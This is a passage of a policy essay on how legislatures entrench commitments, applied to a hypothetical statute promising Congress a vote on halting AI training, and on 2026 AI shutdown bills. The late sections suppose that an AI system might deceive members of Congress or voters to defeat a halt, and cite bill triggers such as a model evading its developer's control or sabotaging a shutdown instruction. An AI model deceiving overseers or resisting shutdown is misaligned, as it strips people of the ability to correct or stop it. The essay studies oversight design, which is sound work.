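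In November 2022 a majority tried to use the same device to protect a policy. The Labour government was moving drinking water, wastewater and stormwater services from local councils to new public bodies. Waatea News' *Three waters entrenchment down the drain* (2022) reported that a Green Party amendment required 60% of members to agree to any change that would allow privatization. Parliament added the clause while sitting under urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly.

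New Zealand's parliamentary rules require an entrenching clause to win the same majority that it would demand for repeal. Labour and the Greens together held about 62% of the seats, enough to pass a clause with a 60% threshold. The clause therefore met Rappaport and McGinnis's condition of symmetric entrenchment, but without the support from the other side that they expect a supermajority to require. If a legislature can choose a new threshold each time, a large enough majority can choose one that it already meets.

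The New Zealand Herald reported that constitutional experts called the clause a "dangerous precedent". It also found that Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and Chris Hipkins, the Leader of the House, had not known about the new amendment until after it passed. Officials had warned more than a year earlier that even Labour's original entrenchment plan could be constitutionally damaging. The Law Society considered the clause "constitutionally objectionable" and a breach of parliamentary norms, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Govt to remove entrenchment clause from Three Waters*.

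On December 4, Hipkins announced that the government would remove the entrenchment clause. In the statement, published by Scoop as *Government To Remove Entrenchment From Three Waters Legislation*, Hipkins defended the aim of keeping water assets public but called the clause "a mistake" because entrenchment usually requires a larger majority, such as 75%. Hipkins also asked a parliamentary committee to tighten the rules. The Greens withdrew their support for the bill, and Labour passed it alone, as Waatea News' *Labour passes three waters alone* (2022) reported.

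A new coalition with about 55% of the seats repealed the water reforms in February 2024. If the clause had survived, the coalition would have been short of the 60% needed to loosen the ownership rules, and New Zealand's courts might have had to decide whether to enforce entrenchment of an ordinary policy.

### Israel's *Bergman* decision

Israel is the closest example of an ordinary legislative majority binding a later one, with a court enforcing the restriction. It has no single written constitution, but its parliament, the Knesset, has passed a series of Basic Laws intended as chapters of a future one. Section 4 of Basic Law: The Knesset (1958) requires equal elections, and only a majority of all members, 61 of 120, can change it.

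In 1969 the Knesset voted to fund parties' election campaigns with public money, but only for parties that already had seats. Aharon Bergman, a lawyer, argued that this violated section 4 of Basic Law: The Knesset, which requires equal elections and can be changed only with 61 votes at every reading. The bill had not received 61 votes at its first reading. In *Bergman v Minister of Finance*, the Supreme Court agreed with Bergman and barred the minister from making the payments. The Knesset could pass the law again with 61 votes or remove the inequality, and it extended funding to new parties.

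*Bergman* is a limited precedent. The government's lawyers did not dispute that the Knesset could bind itself, so the judges left that question undecided. The requirement was also easy to meet, because a governing coalition normally has 61 members and the rule mainly makes them turn up and vote.

### What the successful cases share

In New South Wales and Western Australia, a higher source of law required the legislature to follow its own earlier procedures, and judges were willing to enforce that requirement. European law had similar support in Britain until Parliament decided to leave the European Union. In Israel, the court enforced the requirement without first settling where the requirement's authority came from. New Zealand's reserved provisions have relied mostly on a convention that all the main parties accept.

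Even a higher law that the courts enforce may only delay a determined majority. South Africa's founding statute, which the British Parliament passed in 1909, required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to take away the voting rights of "Coloured" citizens in the Cape. The government tried to do so by ordinary law in 1951, but the highest court struck the law down. The government then enlarged the Senate, filled it with supporters and won its two-thirds majority in 1956.

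A convention lasts only while those who could break it still accept it. By convention, the British Parliament does not normally legislate on matters devolved to Scotland without the Scottish Parliament's consent. Parliament wrote this convention into a statute, but the UK Supreme Court held that the wording created no duty that judges could enforce. Young notes that Parliament then passed Brexit laws without the consent of one or more devolved legislatures, because the pressure to leave the European Union was stronger than the pressure to respect the convention.

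Even if a two-thirds lock replaced clause 7, the example statute could not rely on a higher law or a court to enforce it. It would need a convention, but both parties in the House have already cancelled promised votes.

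## Which designs make a commitment harder to undo?

Drafters who cannot rely on a court, a higher law or a convention can still change what happens when nobody votes. Under the example statute, AI training continues if the House cancels its vote on a halt. Congress could instead make the halt a statutory default, an outcome that takes effect automatically unless someone acts to stop it. Opponents of the halt would then have to pass a law rather than just adopt a special rule in one chamber.

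### Who has to agree

| Design | Who must agree to undo it | How opponents can starve it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Promised vote | A majority of one chamber | The official never certifies an emergency |
| Statutory default | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | No appointments, no money for the agency, no enforcement |
| Default backed by contracts | The same, and the government may owe damages | The government stops performing and waits for a lawsuit |
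| Constitutional rule | Two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states | Congress passes no law to enforce it, or officials ignore it |

If every member votes, 218 representatives can cancel a promised vote. Ending a default set by law also requires the president's agreement and passage in the Senate, where it normally takes 60 votes to get past a filibuster. If the president vetoes the change, overriding the veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

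Contracts make a default more expensive to undo, but they don't give anyone the power to block the change. Congress can still change the law and leave the government to pay damages, as happened in *Winstar*. For example, the government might sign ten-year contracts with inspectors to monitor data centers during an AI halt. If a later Congress abolished the halt, the inspectors could claim money but could not force the halt to continue. Most federal contracts also let the government end them early, which limits what it would owe.

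Opponents often find it easier to keep a commitment from being carried out than to repeal it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the video app TikTok from January 19, 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump suspended the ban on his own by ordering the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that order.

A commitment is harder to undo by withholding money when someone has a legal right to payment. The Affordable Care Act promised to cover part of health insurers' losses, and Congress later blocked most of the funds. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed the insurers, who were claiming about $12 billion. Supporters of an AI halt would gain little from that ruling, because they want training to stop and a court could only award money.

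Even a constitutional rule works only if officials apply it. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, a state that denies the vote to eligible men is supposed to lose seats in the House. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for decades, but Congress never used the rule to take away a seat.

### Military base closures

Nearly every member of Congress wants to keep the military bases in their own district, even if they think the country has too many. The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990 dealt with this by making closure the default. The defense secretary proposed a list, an independent commission revised it, and the president had to accept or reject all of it. If the president accepted the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval within 45 days.

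The Act gave a resolution disapproving the base closures an expedited procedure, but a chamber that cancelled the vote would only have helped the closures proceed, because they took effect unless the resolution became law. Members who wanted to save a base needed the vote, a majority in both chambers, and either the signature of a president who had just approved the list of closures or enough votes to override a veto. They never came close, and in 2005 the House rejected a disapproval resolution by 324 votes to 85.

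The design worked partly because the losses fell on a few districts. Most members could vote for a list that spared their own bases, and nobody could trade one base for another because the resolution allowed no amendments. Closures are also hard to reverse once the troops have left and the land has new owners.

Presidents and Congress still found ways around it. President Clinton accepted the 1995 list but tried to keep thousands of jobs at two maintenance depots, in Texas and California, by having private contractors do the work there. Since 2005, Congress has refused to authorize another round, although the Pentagon has asked for one several times. Without a new round there is no list, so the default never takes effect.

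Congress used a similar design to distribute House seats among the states. The Constitution bases the distribution on a census every ten years, but Congress failed to redistribute seats after the 1920 census. A 1929 law made redistribution automatic if Congress did nothing, and it has happened after every census since.

### Deficit limits that Congress kept changing

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman, set a limit on the federal deficit that fell each year, reaching zero in fiscal year 1991. If the projected deficit was too far above the limit, the default was automatic spending cuts across many programs. Posner and Vermeule class the act with base closing as a weak form of entrenchment.

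Neither chamber of Congress could have stopped these cuts, known as sequestration, by changing its own rules. The U.S. House of Representatives, for example, could not have blocked them with the kind of special rule it used to stop the votes on tariff emergencies. The House rule book prints the Act's voting procedures but omits sequestration because it is not a legislative procedure.

Congress and the president could stop the cuts by acting together, and they did. In 1986, the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Act that let the Comptroller General, an official Congress could remove, determine the cuts. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 but moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, facing very large cuts, it replaced the fixed deficit targets with limits on spending and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits had to be paid for. The deficit for 1991 was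 about $269 billion.

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 revived the rule on new tax cuts and benefits. The White House budget office keeps running totals, called scorecards, of what new laws cost. If the scorecards show a net cost at the end of a session, the president must order cuts to certain benefit programs. Congress usually avoids these cuts by adding a sentence to the expensive law to keep its cost off the scorecards. The spending law of March 2018 included such a sentence, according to a budget report in the Congressional Record (2018).

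The Senate also has its own pay-as-you-go rule. Any senator can invoke it against a bill, and waiving it takes 60 votes. Bernie Sanders invoked it on March 14, 2018 against a bill to loosen banking regulation, and the Senate waived it by 67 votes to 31. Senators therefore use and respect some supermajority requirements, although this one did not stop a large bipartisan majority from waiving the rule.

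Gramm-Rudman threatened programs in every district, so both parties and the president had a reason to escape it. A base-closure list hurt a minority of districts and left the rest better off or unaffected. By that comparison, an automatic halt to one company's training run would probably last longer than an automatic halt to the whole industry.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

Congress made its boldest attempt to entrench an expedited procedure in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Medicare trigger of 2003 had only provided for votes on the program's costs, but the new law created a board whose proposals for savings would take effect without a vote. The text is in the United States Code's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011).

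Each April from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary had to compare the projected growth in spending per patient with a target, initially based on inflation. If growth exceeded the target, the board had until the following January 15 to propose savings. The required savings were capped at 0.5% of projected Medicare spending for 2015, rising to 1.5% for 2018 and later. The board could not ration care, raise premiums or restrict benefits, and until 2019 it could not cut payments to hospitals and some other providers.

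By default, subsection (e) required the health secretary to carry out the board's proposal on August 15 "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and courts could not review how the secretary did it. Before that date, Congress could prevent this by enacting a law that contained a prescribed sentence superseding the recommendations. Subsection (d) set committee deadlines for such a bill and limited Senate consideration to 30 hours, but it barred both chambers from considering a version that saved less than the required amount.

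Subsection (d) also barred the House and Senate from considering any measure that would "repeal or otherwise change this subsection". Because this bar was part of subsection (d), it protected itself, as Posner and Vermeule recommend. The Senate could waive it only by a vote of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Overturning the presiding officer's ruling on the bar took the same number, so on paper a simple majority could not get around it that way, as Senate majorities had done with other rules. The statute included no procedure for the House to waive the bar.

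The statute offered one opportunity to end the whole process. Members had to introduce a joint resolution by February 1, 2017, using the title and single sentence the statute prescribed. The resolution needed the votes of three-fifths of all members of each chamber (261 representatives and 60 senators) and had to become law by August 15, 2017. If it did, the board would close a year later.

Missing this window might also have prevented Congress from blocking later proposals, even with a superseding law. The statute listed two exceptions to the secretary's duty, a superseding law and, for cuts from 2020 onwards, the 2017 resolution. It joined them with the word "and", so read literally, it required both to block those cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* treats the two as alternatives, which seems more sensible. Under either reading, Congress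 could have repealed the section.

### How the lock failed

Congress required 60 senators to waive the procedure, but it ended subsection (d) with an ordinary rulemaking proviso recognizing that either chamber could change the procedure at any time. The proviso also covered the procedure for the 2017 resolution, including its three-fifths requirement.

The House used that power on January 3, 2013, almost four months before the actuary's first comparison was due. It adopted rules providing that subsection (d) "shall not apply" for the next two years, and it repeated the sentence in 2015 and 2017. The Rules Committee explained that subsection (d) limited the House's ability to choose how to consider a recommendation or to repeal the provision (quoted in Hahn, Davis and Liu, *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*, 2017). The procedure remained in force in the Senate.

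When the House switched off subsection (d), the default in subsection (e) stayed in force. If the board had proposed cuts, the secretary would still have had to make them on August 15. The rule change let the House majority vote on repeal, but repeal still needed the Senate and the president.

The House could probably have ignored the bar even without those rules. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that special rules routinely waive every objection to a bill, so a member might never be able to invoke subsection (d). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce nevertheless seems to have taken the bar seriously. The repeal bill in its *Medicare Decisions Accountability Act of 2011* (2012) would have abolished the board and the automatic cuts but expressly left subsection (d) in place, presumably so that the bill would not "repeal or otherwise change" it.

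Nobody ever served on the board. The president was supposed to nominate 15 full-time members for the Senate to confirm, but President Obama nominated none. Congress also took back $10 million of the $15 million it had provided for 2012, even though the money came from Medicare's trust funds and did not depend on an annual spending bill.

If the board missed its January deadline, the statute gave the health secretary ten days to write a proposal instead, which would take effect in the same way. Opponents therefore could not stop the cuts by refusing to confirm board members. However, this rule could have given one official a power that Congress had meant to divide among 15 people with different backgrounds.

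It never mattered, because spending growth stayed below the target. In 2015 and 2016, Medicare's trustees forecast that growth would exceed the target in 2017. In July 2017, the actuary found that it had not, and the first year it was expected to do so moved to 2021. According to Hahn and colleagues, this was why the board had no members.

It was also why the courts never decided whether the design was constitutional. Eric Novack, an Arizona doctor, argued that Congress had given the board lawmaking power with too little guidance, and feared that the board would cut Medicare's payments to doctors. In *Coons v. Lew* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside a lower court's ruling on that argument and ordered the case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction because the threatened harm depended on events that might never happen. In March 2015, the Supreme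 Court declined to review the decision.

The 2017 window closed without a vote in either chamber, although members had introduced three resolutions in time. LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017) shows that one of them had 25 Republican sponsors and died in the Senate Finance Committee. Repeal had much wider support. In July, the health industry representative Grealy (2017) told a House subcommittee, in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, that majorities of both chambers had sponsored some form of it. But the window's terms required more than a majority, and the new forecast had removed the urgency.

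The House passed an ordinary repeal bill that November under a special rule that waived all objections (Congressional Record, 2017). The Senate did not take it up. Instead, Senate leaders put repeal into a budget deal that raised spending limits by $300 billion over two years, according to BioCentury's *Senate budget deal repeals IPAB* (2018). On February 9, 2018, the Senate voted 73 to 26 to end debate and 71 to 28 to pass the deal. In the final debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Honoring Hometown Heroes Act* (2018), senators discussed the national debt, and none invoked the bar in subsection (d).

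The House Rules Committee's special rule waived all objections to considering the deal, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018). The House adopted the rule by 224 votes to 193, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 68*. The repeal took effect the same day, less than six months after the statute's only window for ending the process closed.

The repeal shows that Congress paid no attention to the window, but not whether a bare Senate majority would have respected the three-fifths requirement. Seventy-three senators voted to end debate, so the Senate probably had the 60 votes to waive the bar if anyone had invoked it.

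The provision for automatic cuts protected the board better than the procedural lock in subsection (d) did. House Republicans voted for repeal as early as March 2012, and they used a simple resolution to exempt the House from subsection (d). But they could not abolish the automatic cuts while the Senate or President Obama disagreed, and the law lasted almost eight years. It might have been repealed sooner if the cuts had begun, because doctors and drug companies would then have had actual losses to complain about.

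### Emergency powers that run out

Base closure and the Medicare board both put the burden on people who wanted to stop the government from acting, but a default can also put the burden on people who want the government to continue.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (Yale Law Journal, 2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed such a default for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. A president could act alone for a week or two. After that, the powers would lapse unless a majority of the legislature approved them for about two months. The next renewal would require 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a version with fewer steps, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

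Ackerman's escalator makes an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts, unlike symmetric entrenchment, which keeps a single threshold. At the last stage, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman wanted this because a frightened majority may keep renewing powers it no longer needs.

Congress could probably adopt an escalator by statute, because it would only be adding conditions to a power it gives the president. But a later Congress could remove the conditions by ordinary law. If 55% of each chamber and the president wanted to continue an emergency after the threshold had reached 60%, they could pass a new statute to do it, provided they could overcome a filibuster. The escalator would stop a president who lacked a majority in Congress more reliably than one who had a majority.

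Representative Chip Roy of Texas has drafted a simpler version, without rising thresholds. Under the June 2026 text of his House bill, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution, and Congress would have to approve it again every year. If Congress did not approve, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that term.

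At present, Congress can end an emergency over the president's objection only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Under Roy's text, the president would need majorities in both chambers to keep an emergency in place, so it would end if House leaders cancelled the vote to protect it.

The text includes an expedited procedure for the approval resolution and a rulemaking proviso that covers only the section on voting. The 30-day limit is in a different section, so neither chamber could suspend it with a rule of its own. The text also provides that a later law can override it only by naming it expressly, but courts would probably treat that requirement as advice on interpretation.

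The proposal has a large gap because it would keep the old procedure for emergencies in which the president uses only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the tariff emergencies of 2025.

### Two new versions of the example statute

The example statute could use either kind of default. The first version follows base closure:

1. A designated official certifies an AI emergency and names the training or deployment to stop. This is day zero.
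2. The halt takes effect at the end of day seven, unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval.
3. That resolution gets the original expedited procedure, with a final vote by day seven.
4. The halt continues until the official withdraws the certificate or Congress ends it by law.
5. The rulemaking proviso applies only to clause 3.

If the House cancels its vote, the halt begins anyway. A president who supports the halt can veto a resolution disapproving it, and 34 senators can then sustain the veto. Opponents who miss the seven-day deadline lose the expedited procedure, so they need 60 senators to end the halt through ordinary legislation.

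The second version combines Roy's 30-day limit with Ackerman's escalator:

1. The halt takes effect as soon as the official certifies an emergency.
2. It ends on day 30 unless Congress approves it by joint resolution, under the same expedited procedure.
3. Each approval lasts 60 days. The first takes a simple majority of each chamber, the second 60%, the third 70% and any later one 80%.
4. Without approval, the official may not certify an emergency over the same training or deployment again.
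5. The rulemaking proviso applies only to the expedited procedure in clause 2.

A hostile House majority could still prevent approval by cancelling the vote, but it could not remove the first 30 days by itself. This version suits an emergency that engineers can fix within a month, such as a security flaw. If the danger lasts longer, opponents win by doing nothing, as under the original statute.

| | Original statute | Halt unless Congress refuses | Halt that runs out |
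|---|---|---|---|
| One chamber cancels its vote | No halt | Halt begins on day seven and continues | Halt ends on day 30 |
| President opposes the halt | Can veto it | Can sign a disapproval if Congress passes one | Can veto an extension |
| A mistaken certificate, if Congress does nothing | No halt | Halt of unlimited length | Halt of 30 days |

### The price of a wrong certificate

A mistaken certificate takes up a few hours of debate in Congress under the original statute, but it stops lawful work under the new versions. The company loses money, its customers lose a product, and researchers may lose results that would have helped people. If competitors abroad continue, the halt may also shift the work to less careful developers.

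How much this matters depends on how often the official is wrong and how long the mistakes last. Suppose a halt costs $10 million a day and four out of five certificates are false alarms. Suppose also that Congress would have voted down every false alarm under the original statute but cancelled the vote in half of the real emergencies.

Under the version that expires, false alarms cost an average of $240 million per certificate, because 80% of certificates are false alarms and each causes a 30-day halt at $10 million a day. The default changes the outcome of one certificate in ten, because one in five is a real emergency and Congress would have cancelled the vote in half of those. The design is worth its cost if a 30-day halt in a real emergency prevents more than $2.4 billion of harm. If mistaken halts under the other version lasted a year, that threshold would be $29.2 billion, although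 a longer halt could also prevent more harm.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm from halts in real emergencies, but it still helps compare the designs. A 30-day limit caps the harm from a mistake, while the base-closure version relies on Congress, the president or the official to correct it.

An official deciding whether an AI emergency exists is likely to make mistakes. Medicare's actuaries had decades of spending data and a precise formula, but two successive annual forecasts gave the wrong year for the Independent Payment Advisory Board's first cuts. The official would have less data and no agreed formula. The statute could require a second official to agree, which would reduce false alarms but give opponents another person to pressure.

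Either version would also attract lawsuits. Novack lost because no cut had happened, but an AI company would be harmed on the first day of a halt. It could argue that Congress had given the official too much power with too little guidance, or that the certificate had no factual basis. Congress could try to bar these suits, as it did for the Medicare board's cuts, but that would make a wrong certificate harder to correct. If Congress allowed the suits, a single judge might suspend the halt before Congress had voted.

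Neither version would work if the official's job were vacant or the president refused to enforce the halt. Congress could copy the Medicare law's defense against a vacancy by transferring the duty to a named deputy. Protecting the official from dismissal would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that a president must be free to remove the sole head of an agency with significant executive power. A default gives Congress little protection against a president who ignores the halt, as Trump ignored the TikTok ban. Congress could let private parties sue to enforce the halt, but they would have to show that the continued training was injuring them.

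## Could an AI emergency vote survive a majority that manipulation had turned against it?

A majority formed by deception could cancel a promised vote just as an honest one could, because a member's vote counts the same even if it rests on a lie. An AI company, a foreign government or an AI system could create such a majority by deceiving enough members of Congress, or the voters and advisers they listen to. Whether the example statute could survive that majority depends on how many people it takes to stop the process at each stage, and how hard they would be to win over.

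The test has to use a hypothetical statute because the most detailed emergency bills of 2026 give the decision to a cabinet member rather than promising Congress a vote.

### Emergency powers in the AI bills of 2026

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The secretary of commerce could order such a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

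In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer. It would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, but Congress would not vote on it at any stage.

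The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could still pass its own halt, but only through the ordinary process, which includes the filibuster.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. The secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had already occurred, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people. The secretary would have to report to Congress, which again would not vote.

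Other proposals are less detailed or put the decision elsewhere. On November 19, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the outline does not specify what evidence would meet that standard. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, leaked in October, would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised revisions.

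California is considering a shutdown power too. A hostile House majority could not use a special rule to block a state's shutdown power, because Congress would have to pass a law to override that power.

The nearest thing to a promised vote is in the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export bill that would require the administration to notify Congress before it approves sales of advanced AI chips to China and five other countries. Congress would have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, describes that resolution as expedited. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

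FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares the review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, since a House committee can stop an arms-sale resolution by not acting on it. The chips would also ship if Congress failed to act. According to Congress.wiki, a bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi would reverse that default by barring each shipment of advanced chips to China, with narrow exceptions, until Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it.

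Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give Congress a smaller decision. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the AI systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill has no fast track for that resolution, so opponents could filibuster it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on the bill itself in September 2026.

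### One person to persuade, or several

A cabinet secretary can act within hours, which is a good reason to give one the power. But anyone who wanted to prevent an order under the FRONTIER Act would only need to win over the secretary, or a president willing to dismiss the secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, points out that the bill doesn't require the secretary to act on the reports that come in.

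The example statute is more exposed in this respect. A halt needs the secretary's certificate, a House majority, a Senate majority and the president's signature, and losing any one of them normally prevents it. If each independently had an 80% chance of resisting a manipulation campaign, all four would resist only about 41% of the time, compared with 64% for the secretary and the president alone.

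Those percentages are invented, and the four would not be independent, because one campaign could reach them all. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of a vote, which is that members of Congress would have to cancel or defeat the halt in public. A secretary can decide not to act without anyone outside the department knowing there was a decision to make.

### The example statute, stage by stage

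Suppose the example statute is already law and the majority party holds 220 House seats to the minority's 215, as Republicans did after the 2024 election. Suppose also that the majority's leaders oppose any halt and the minority wants one. The table shows what opponents of the halt would need if every member voted.

| Stage | What opponents need | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Opening-day rules | 218 representatives | Three defectors willing to vote against their party's rules |
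| Certificate | The official, or a president who will dismiss the official | Nothing in the example statute |
| Special rule | 218 representatives | Three defectors, with about a day to organize |
| Clock | 218 representatives, or a recess already under way | Three defectors, or nothing during a recess |
| Final vote | 218 representatives or 51 senators | Nothing |
| President's signature | The president, plus 146 representatives or 34 senators | Two-thirds of both chambers |
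| Repeal of the statute | 218 representatives, normally 60 senators, and the president | The filibuster and the veto |

The majority's first opportunity to switch off the AI procedure comes before any emergency, when a new House adopts its rules. One sentence in those rules can disable the procedure for two years, as happened to the Medicare trigger in 2009. Three members of the majority could defeat the whole rules resolution, but that would disrupt the first day of the new House over a procedure that nobody had yet needed. They could also join the minority in refusing to end debate, which would let someone propose deleting the sentence. The Republicans who defeated the tariff rule in February 2026 had a similar option and did not take it.

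This is probably the easiest stage for a manipulator. With no dangerous model in the news, the manipulator would only need to convince leaders that the procedure is outdated or badly drafted, which might be true. The Senate's version would survive, but the House could prevent a halt by not voting on one.

The certificate requires no votes, but the official might believe a false report that the model is safe, or might fear being fired. Congress could do little to protect the official's job, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. President Trump, in office until January 2029, is unlikely to encourage a certificate. In September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", in a post that Solender cites.

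A more specific trigger would make it harder for the official to ignore a warning. The AI Kill Switch Act uses some measurable triggers, including ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. But these start the process only after people have died or lost money, and an emergency vote is most useful before then. Congress could also require companies' outside auditors to send it the evidence they send the official. Members would then at least know if the official had received a warning and done nothing.

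### Three defectors

If the official does certify an emergency, the leaders' quickest response is a special rule that cancels the vote. If *d* majority members vote against the rule and *c* minority members vote for it, it receives 220 − *d* + *c* votes in favor and 215 + *d* − *c* against. Without minority support, the rule passes 218 to 217 if two majority members defect, but fails 217 to 218 if three do.

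Each minority member who supports the rule raises the number of defectors needed by one. Members unwilling to vote against their leaders could stay away instead, but that is less effective, because it would take five absences to defeat the rule with a tie at 215.

The House came close to these numbers on September 1, 2026, when five Republicans voted against their party's rule for bills on mining, whales and other subjects (Roll Call, *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by*, 2026). The rule still passed, 210 to 208, because two Democrats supported it. If they had voted with their party, it would have failed, 208 to 210. One of them was the lead cosponsor of the whale bill, so leaders who wanted to cancel an AI vote could improve their chances by attaching the cancellation to something a few minority members want.

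Defections can also be much larger. On June 30, 2026, a rule for the annual defense bill and other measures failed by 198 votes to 224, with 13 Republicans defecting. Roll Call's *Recess to start early in House after GOP frustration boils over* (2026) counted 14 Republican no votes, but one was from Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who voted no only so that he could call for a second vote.

McCarthy and Hill (2026) note in *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen* that several Republicans were also absent. Their absence made each defector more powerful. If Scalise and all 13 had voted yes, the rule would have passed by 212 to 210, so a single holdout would have tied the vote and defeated the rule. Attendance could matter as much in an AI emergency, when members have only a few days to get to Washington.

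The June defeat was the second time that month that Republicans stalled their leaders' agenda. The week before, leaders had postponed a vote on another rule to avoid a similar revolt. So members of a small majority are willing to block special rules.

The June rebels were not protecting a promised vote. Most wanted progress on a voter identification bill or on immigration, and one was also annoyed that leaders had refused to allow an amendment about UFO records. Lauren Boebert said the rule was already failing when she voted no, "so I just decided to play". The tariff rule of February 2026 is much better evidence for the AI case, but the defectors in that vote had constituents who were paying the tariffs. An AI emergency might have no comparable group of voters, at least in its first week.

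The defectors would also have to win every time, because the example statute would let leaders try again on each remaining day. Scalise's maneuver likewise allowed leaders to bring the same rule back, and Roll Call reported that they could then lose only three Republican votes and still pass it if everyone voted. Leaders could also bargain with individual members, as Speaker Mike Johnson did in June when he rewrote part of the rule to win over Anna Paulina Luna. Luna didn't accept, but a less determined member might have.

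The larger the majority, the more defectors it takes to defeat a rule cancelling the emergency vote. In a House divided 235 to 200, it would take 18. Democrats won the House by a wide margin in November 2026, so three defectors will not be enough for the next two years.

In the Senate, a majority could set a precedent that the resolution does not qualify for expedited treatment. If a party with 56 seats tried this and everyone else opposed it, seven defectors would be sure to stop it.

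### An empty chamber

After the June defeat, House leaders gave up on the rule and sent members home early for the July 4 recess. They could respond to a failed cancellation by sending members home again, which would prevent the House from voting on a halt while it was away.

The 2008 bank rescue law directed congressional leaders to call members back, but the example statute has no such clause. Solender reported that in September 2026 the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. If the official had certified an emergency on the first day of that recess, day seven would have passed about five weeks before members returned. Opponents would not have had to hold a vote or explain themselves.

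A recall clause would help prevent an ordinary recess from delaying the vote, but a determined majority could set the clause aside like the rest of the procedure.

The deadline could instead count only days on which the chamber meets. A bill in the U.S. Congress on national emergencies, for example, would give the House 20 legislative days and the Senate 20 session days to approve a president's declaration. If the example statute did the same, the deadline would not expire during a recess, but the vote would wait until members came back. For an emergency, it seems better to use a calendar deadline combined with a recall clause and a provision that makes a missed vote the first business when the House next meets.

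### When the majority votes no

Suppose the vote survives all of this. How much that achieves depends on what members think of the halt.

Suppose first that ten of the majority party's 220 members favor the halt. With the 215 members of the minority, they have 225 votes, enough to pass it. But if only two of the ten will oppose their leaders on a special rule that blocks the vote, the rule passes by 218 to 217, and the House never votes on a halt that most members support. If a third joins them, the rule fails and the halt passes by 225 to 210.

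Members will not always defy their leaders to get a result they want. In February 2026, only three Republicans voted against the rule to block the tariff votes, but six voted the next day to end the Canada emergency.

If someone convinces 20 members of the minority that the danger is invented, only 205 representatives still favor the halt. The three defectors ensure that the vote is held, as before, but the House rejects the halt by 230 to 205.

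The expedited procedure can keep party leaders, a slow committee or a filibuster from blocking a majority that wants a halt, but it cannot make a majority vote for a halt it opposes, even if manipulation caused that opposition. Members can also refuse earlier by voting down the motion to take up the resolution, which the example statute does not prevent.

Even with 225 members in favor of a halt, a manipulator who understood this would only need to persuade one of the three defectors to stay loyal on the special rule. That member would not have to be convinced that the model was safe and could keep supporting the halt in public. The argument might be about procedure, the other bills in the rule or a promise of a later vote, and it would be hard to distinguish from normal party discipline.

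Even if both chambers voted for the halt, a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could veto it. Supporters would then need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him or her. In the first case above, they would be 65 votes short in the House.

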